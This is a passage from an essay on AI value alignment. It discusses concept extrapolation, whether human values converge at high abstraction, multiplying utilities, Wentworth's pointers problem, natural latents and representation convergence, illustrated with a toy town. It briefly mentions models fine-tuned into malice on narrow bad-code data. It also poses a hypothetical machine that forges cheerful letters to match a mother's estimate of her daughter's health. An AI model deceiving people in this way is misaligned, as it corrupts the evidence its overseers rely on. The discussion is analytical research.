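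It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow examples is unrealistic, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. If a model sees many ordinary conversations in which it behaves well, "be malicious" no longer fits its training data. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins ruled out "go right" in the same way.

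### Whether any test changes the world model

De Blanc's problem requires a system to get a new model of the world in which the old variable is missing, and none of these experiments does this. The coin and the end wall were both visible throughout, and only the correlation between them changed. The language models had already learned about malice and deception before they were fine-tuned on bad code.

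In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong instead places all such cases on a continuum, from recognising a car in a new colour to replacing one's whole picture of reality. He counts HappyFaces as a small change of world model because the AI learns that words and facial expressions can vary separately.

He supports this with pictures of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also be a feature, and any of them would fit the labels. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if new pictures combine a zero with a one, and between left and right if the left and right halves of the digits vary separately. The new data therefore help decide which features are worth considering, as the unlabelled examples do in DivDis.

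That is some progress on producing candidates, but these tests remain at the easy end of Armstrong's continuum. The designers knew both features beforehand and made sure the new data included examples with each feature but not the other. They also had a correct answer to score the result against. Armstrong says his group started with image classification to get practical experience, not because it was especially relevant.

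A harder test would resemble the doctor's discovery that Bob carries an infection without symptoms. The designers would have to leave infections out of the agent's original model, let the agent learn about them later, and see whether it still counted Bob as healthy. To score its answer, they would have to find out what the townspeople think, and the townspeople might not agree.

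## Whether people and machines mean the same thing by an abstract value

If the townspeople disagree about a hard case, they could look for a more general statement that they all accept. In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Ruthenis conjectures that most of humanity could find one. He hypothesizes that at some very high level of abstraction, most people's preferences converge to the same utility function over the same variable, perhaps human flourishing or people's power to get what they want.

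His example is two people with opposite tastes. One loves pizza and hates seafood so much that merely knowing it exists offends them, and the other is the reverse. Their ideal worlds are incompatible, but both would be happy enough in a world where everyone eats what they like and nobody has to go near the food they hate. Both want tasty food, even though they disagree about dishes.

Ruthenis also gives a counting argument, which he says supports the hypothesis only slightly. Higher levels have fewer variables with fewer states, so some conflicting concrete preferences must become the same abstract preference.

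In the town, there are 40,320 ways to rank the eight states without ties, 24 ways to rank the four counts, and only two ways to rank "a majority is well" and "a majority is ill". So among any three people who have a preference at the top level, at least two must agree. Because this is true whatever they want, their agreement is no evidence that they have anything in common. Two people who each chose a top-level ranking by tossing a coin would agree half the time.

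Counting does not make everyone agree either. Suppose an enemy of Alice's wants her to be ill exactly as much as her mother wants her to be well. Averaging over classes leaves the two opposed at every level except those where both become indifferent. Ruthenis accepts that sadists and people who want to kill everyone will stay outside any consensus.

The best case for the hypothesis is a pair like Alice's mother, who cares only about Alice, and Bob's brother, who cares only about Bob. If all eight states are equally likely, they value majorities identically. At level 0 they disagree about four states, since the mother prefers 100 and 101 and the brother prefers 010 and 011. Each majority class contains one state the mother prefers and one the brother prefers, so the differences cancel at the level of majorities, even though the two people still disagree just as much at level 0.

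Ruthenis tentatively extends the idea to history. If pizza-lovers rule for one century and seafood-lovers for the next, their particular aims may cancel out while both make tasty food more available. He thinks this might explain why the world mostly gets better, though he admits the pattern could be too noisy to be useful. The idea could also fail in the town. Suppose everyone is ill and the mother and the brother take turns in power. The mother cures only Alice. When the brother takes over, Alice falls ill again and he cures only Bob. The town then alternates between 100 and 010. Both rulers would rather hear that most people are well than that most are ill, but most people stay ill under both.

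### One goal and two rankings

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objects that a high-level description with fewer degrees of freedom still leaves open how it maps onto concrete states. Suppose we describe the world only as "good" or "bad" and allow two actions, staying in the current state or swapping to the other. Nearly everyone will recommend the same policy of making the world good. But two people who disagree completely about which concrete states are good will disagree about what to do.

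Suppose only Carol is well and there is one dose of medicine. Giving it to Alice leads to 101, and giving it to Bob leads to 011. Both plans produce a healthy majority, so they are equally good by the top-level value that the mother and the brother share. But the mother ranks 101 above 011, and the brother ranks them the other way round.

Ruthenis replies that the objection rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that the environment largely determines which abstractions are good, so many different minds will find the same ones. He argues that people's interests may decide which system they study, such as the publishing industry, but that its good simplifications are facts about the system. Someone with a complete description of a huge number of particles might discover that they make up two bodies orbiting each other, and this would be true whatever anyone valued. A proper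 abstraction would give two neutral states, A and B, rather than "good" and "bad", which are not objective in this way. The convergence hypothesis says that all human values would favour the same one of these two states.

The commenter accepts that both food-lovers can recognise "food that a person finds tasty" as a good abstraction, but thinks it is no longer an abstraction of the food-lovers' values, because they can't use it to choose particular actions as they can with their own values.

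The commenter seems right about this, even if Ruthenis is right about abstractions. Whether a majority is well is a fact anyone can check, and the mother and the brother understand it the same way, but they still want different people to get the dose. An objective description can guarantee that they are talking about the same class of states without giving them the same preferences among those states.

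The food example also depends on an ambiguity. "I want tasty food" is a sentence that both people could say, but it means "tasty to me", which is a different function of the world for each speaker. The same is true of "the person I love is well" in the town:

| State | A majority is well | "The person I love is well", said by Alice's mother | "The person I love is well", said by Bob's brother |
|---|---|---|---|
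| 110 | True | True | True |
| 101 | True | True | False |
| 011 | True | False | True |
| 100 | False | True | False |

The speakers could remove the ambiguity by saying "everyone should have food they find tasty". This would be a fully shared value, but it requires each speaker to care whether the other enjoys their food, and their original preferences don't imply that they do.

Ruthenis answers with his own small model, which has six concrete states, a to f. The abstract state x covers a, b and c, and y covers d, e and f. One person ranks a above b above c, another ranks c above b above a, and both think that d, e and f are far worse. When each person's values are averaged within x and within y, both people prefer x. Neither gets everything they want, but both would be happy enough with any state in x.

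This works only if the gap between the classes is larger than the gaps inside them. That isn't the case for Alice's mother, who ranks 100, where most people are ill, above 011, where most are well.

The commenter then gives a case where the agreement is useless even though every state in x is better than every state in y. Let a be the commenter's ideal world, c a flatworm's ideal world, b the world as it is, and d, e and f worlds designed to be bad for both. The commenter and the flatworm agree that x is better than y. But the world is already in x, so their agreement doesn't help them decide what to do, and the commenter won't stop trying to improve the world just because a flatworm likes it as it is. Ruthenis replies that people needn't bargain with a flatworm that they don't care about and that has little power over them. He adds that a finer model would allow better compromises, such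 as leaving one cubic mile around the flatworm untouched. That compromise is sensible, but finding it requires going back to the concrete states.

### Multiplying people's utilities

If people's most abstract values turn out to differ, Ruthenis still wants to combine them into one utility function. He recommends multiplying people's utilities rather than adding them, because a sum is vulnerable to "utility monsters", people who get so much utility from resources that maximising the sum would mean giving them nearly everything.

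| Plan | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Carol's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Alice | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Treat all alike | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The sum favours the first plan, and the product favours the second. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* mistakenly describes maximising the product as maximising the expected utility of a randomly chosen human. That expected utility is the sum divided by the number of people. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of a random person's utility, which gives extra weight to people who have little.

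The product has the advantage that nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by 1,000, both products grow by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But the product depends on where zero falls on each person's scale. If we add 10 to all of Bob's and Carol's utilities, which changes nothing about what either of them would choose, the products become 1,089 and 507, and the plan that favours Alice wins. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each person, and that decision can determine which plan wins.

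Under uncertainty, multiplying people's utilities can also recommend a gamble that everyone rejects, even when they all have the same values. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each assign a utility of k to an outcome that leaves k people well. They all prefer a plan that certainly leaves two people well, with a utility of 2, to an equal chance of three or none, with an expected utility of 1.5. The product of their utilities is k³, which has an expected value of 8 under the safe plan and 13.5 under the gamble, so the combined function recommends the gamble.

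Working out each person's expected utility before multiplying would avoid this. The safe plan then scores 8 and the gamble about 3.4. But in the case of the mother and the brother, either 101 or 011 for certain gives one of them 0, so the product is 0. A coin toss between the two states gives each of them 1/2, so the product is 1/4. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. Many people would call that fair, but no utility function over the states can produce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the two results' utilities and can't be higher than both. So this version gives up Ruthenis's aim of finding a single utility function for humanity.

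The economist John Harsanyi proved that this conflict is general. If a group has its own utility function and always respects unanimous preferences, including preferences about gambles, its function must be a weighted sum of its members' functions. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay notes that the theorem leaves the weights open. People's choices don't reveal the weights either. In one of the commenter's examples, either you get ice cream and I get stabbed, or neither happens, and we each care only about ourselves. You prefer the first outcome and I prefer the second, but nothing in the form of those preferences shows that the stabbing matters more.

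### Variables in someone else's model

So far the mother, the brother and the mayor have all described the town in the same terms, but an AI system may not. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. In other worlds the mass graves reach the news, and the person ranks those low. The AI may conclude that people object to genocide only when they hear about it.

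People want the world to be a certain way, and don't just want to believe that it is. But the things they care about are mostly latent variables, which an agent infers instead of observing directly. Trees are latent variables, and so is a stranger's happiness. These variables are part of a person's own model of the world, and some of them may not correspond to anything real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts.

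The AI could describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But the person can't foresee all the consequences, and their model of the world may not include some of the actions, just as premodern people's models didn't include genetic engineering. Watching what the person does won't reveal everything they value either, because people also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

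Wentworth's pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to a latent variable in a person's model, and to find which functions of which variables do so. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but one that uses its own model may have no variable for what the person values. An agent that replaces its own model of the world faces a similar difficulty, but in the pointers problem both models remain in use and the AI can still ask the person.

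Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that researchers shouldn't impose a general method of matching models from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a mismatch. He also thinks that an AI has to learn how people form beliefs as well as what they value. Even with a perfect copy of a person's utility function, an AI could make plans that the person had good reason to reject if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and the person didn't trust this belief. Demski wants the AI to use the standards for forming beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than copy their actual mistakes. Those standards include what to do when a thing they value turns out not to exist.

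Demski separates the mismatch between models from several problems that tend to come with it. One is that people couldn't evaluate a whole world even if they had the right variables. Another is that their choices are compatible with many different utility functions. An AI might also change what people want to make them easier to satisfy.

To handle the mismatch, he suggests a test that requires no shared variable, which is that the AI's estimates should, in the person's own judgment, track the truth about what the person values. Suppose Alice's mother judges her daughter's health from letters, and a machine judges it from blood samples without having any variable called "well". The machine could match the mother's own estimate by forging cheerful letters, but this wouldn't help it track what she believes to be the truth, because she doesn't consider a forged letter a sign of health. She can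 also believe that the machine tracks Alice's health better than she does, just as people trust a good psychiatrist to recognise depression.

This is a better target than a translation that both sides must fully accept. But it relies on the mother's judgement about what counts as evidence, and a mother who trusted a quack would approve of the quack's machine. Demski can appeal to what she would think on reflection, but if Ruthenis is right, her conclusion may depend on what she happens to see first.

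### Natural latents

Wentworth thinks some latent variables point to something outside a person's head. An alien with a completely different model could notice that trees resemble each other and that examining one gives information about the rest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize this idea in *Natural Latents*.

Suppose that winters in a district are either mild or severe. Each person is ill with probability 0.2 in a mild winter and 0.8 in a severe one, independently of everyone else given the type of winter. Two clinics, one in the north and one in the south, each keep records on 100 people. X₁ denotes the northern records, X₂ the southern records and Λ the severity of the winter.

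- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For someone who already knows that the winter is severe, the northern records say nothing more about the southern ones.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. If more than half of the people in one clinic's records are ill, the winter is almost certainly severe. Guessing in this way goes wrong less than once in a billion winters.

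A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The severity of the winter meets the second only approximately, which is normal for interesting cases. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one set of records. With 100 people per clinic, this entropy is close to zero. If each clinic had one patient, it would be about 0.72 bits, and a guess at Λ would be wrong one time in five.

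Their example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, one chunk gives almost no further information about another far away. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same probabilistic predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. They assume that both agents divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. The first agent can then guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that is, if and only if its own latent is natural.

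Mediation means that the second agent's latent must contain anything the two clinics' records have in common. That includes the first agent's latent if it can be worked out from either set of records. Conversely, the second agent could use the northern records themselves as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are always independent given X₁, or it could use the southern records. The first agent's latent can be a function of each of these choices only if it can be worked out from either set of records alone, which is redundancy.

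The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions become less exact. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats the process. The two batches usually give the same answer. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. A yes-or-no question has that much uncertainty when its less likely answer has a probability of 1.6 per cent. This is small for most purposes, but an optimiser that searches for unusual cases may concentrate on that 1.6 per cent.

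The theorem is about variables and contains no utility functions. Suppose a doctor and a nurse each keep a complete and correct list of who is well. Whether a majority is well can be read off either list, so it satisfies redundancy. It isn't a natural latent, because someone who knows that a majority is well can still learn from the doctor's list that the nurse's list reads 101. But half of the argument still applies, so any agent whose latent explains why the lists agree can work out whether a majority is well. By the same reasoning, it can work out whether Alice is well, whether Bob is well, and whether the number of well people is odd. The theorem therefore gives the mother and the brother the same assurance that a machine can represent what each cares about, but it doesn't help in deciding between them.

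The assumption that both agents make the same predictions also limits how far the theorem applies to a value in a new situation. Before the new medicine separated health from mood, agents who read "well" differently made the same predictions and could translate perfectly between their terms. The medicine broke the translation because their readings differed only in cases that all the agents had given zero probability.

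Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have solved the problem of values, and they say agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to the latents they refer to. They also think minds with limited capacity will often come to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that explains how the observations are related. This seems likely for minds whose main task is prediction, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

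### Whether different models share concepts

As evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before hearing it. They also note that researchers have found many human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks and have successfully combined parts of different networks.

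This is good evidence about words like "cat", but most of the values in dispute are more like "freedom". *Convergence of abstractions*, a short page on a research programme into how abstraction works, notes that people tend to share the concepts "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether some colours are blue or green, and about how "freedom" applies to a particular situation. It asks when such differences are mistakes and when they come from different goals.

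In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. A representation is a set of coordinates for each input, and researchers compare two models by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

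In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence that models converge. They found that the usual similarity scores depend on model size. Wider networks, which use more coordinates per input, score higher even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more layers, so comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match is more likely to produce a high score by luck. After correcting for both effects, they found little evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs, but they did find that models agree about which inputs are close neighbours. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the original, since models that shared the whole arrangement would also share neighbours.

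A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separates agreement about which items are related from agreement about how far apart they are, both for close neighbours and for the arrangement as a whole. Its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, suggests that agreement about which items are related is more robust.

Shared neighbours would help translate values but wouldn't be enough, because two models could both place "fair" next to "just" and "equal" and still draw the boundary between fair and unfair in different places. The twelve language models that Zhang and colleagues tested had all learned the words for the values in question, but they often acted on those values differently.

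*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions this whole line of evidence on philosophical grounds. The paper accepts that models may converge on a common statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but argues that this is not enough to support the idea of a single underlying reality. It cites the disjunction problem from philosophy. If something in a mind responds both to horses and to cows seen at dusk, it is hard to say whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk". Some of the similarity between models may reflect spurious correlations, and the paper suggests that researchers need to look at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. That seems right for values in particular, since the safest definition of "well" also depended on what people used the word for.

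### Whether people agree on principles

Political scientists have studied a similar question in people. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), James Prothro and Charles Grigg interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. More than nine in ten agreed with each of several general principles, such as that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. The researchers then asked about ten specific applications, and fewer than nine in ten agreed on each one. Fewer than half would have let a Communist give a speech in their city in favour of communism.

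Herbert McClosky found much the same pattern in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), which compared a national sample with people active in the two main parties. Ordinary voters overwhelmingly supported free speech in general but were much more divided about specific cases. The party activists applied the principles more consistently.

These surveys support part of what Ruthenis says, since people did agree more about the abstract statements. They support the objection to his hypothesis more strongly, because the agreement didn't carry over to what should happen in the respondents' own cities. Some respondents may also have agreed with a principle whether or not they believed it, since few Americans in 1960 would have wanted to tell an interviewer that they disagreed with one like "Democracy is the best form of government."

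The results don't show why people disagreed about the applications. Some may have understood "the minority" to exclude Communists, in which case people meant different things by the same phrase. Others may have accepted the principle but thought that national security mattered more. Still others may not have noticed what the principle implied. In Prothro and Grigg's study, better-educated respondents gave more consistent answers, which suggests that lack of thought explains some of the disagreement and that discussing the cases might reduce it.

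For *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country, how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, one of which was for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in order to respond well, and wrote up the answer as a value. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which an arrow leads from one value to another that participants considered wiser for the same situation.

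About 89 per cent of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and about 89 per cent considered the final graph fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. This is encouraging, given how divisive the requests were, but people can consider a process fair and still disagree with its result. The participants also decided how a chatbot should advise someone, which may be much easier to agree on than whether abortion should be legal.

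The study is only weak evidence for convergence at the top of a hierarchy, because the interviews moved participants from slogans towards what they would attend to in one particular situation, and so they didn't reach agreement by making their values more abstract. In the town, this would mean asking the mother and the brother what a nurse with one dose should consider, instead of whether they both want most people to be well. They might agree that she should treat whoever is in more danger, which would give them a rule for choosing between 101 and 011.
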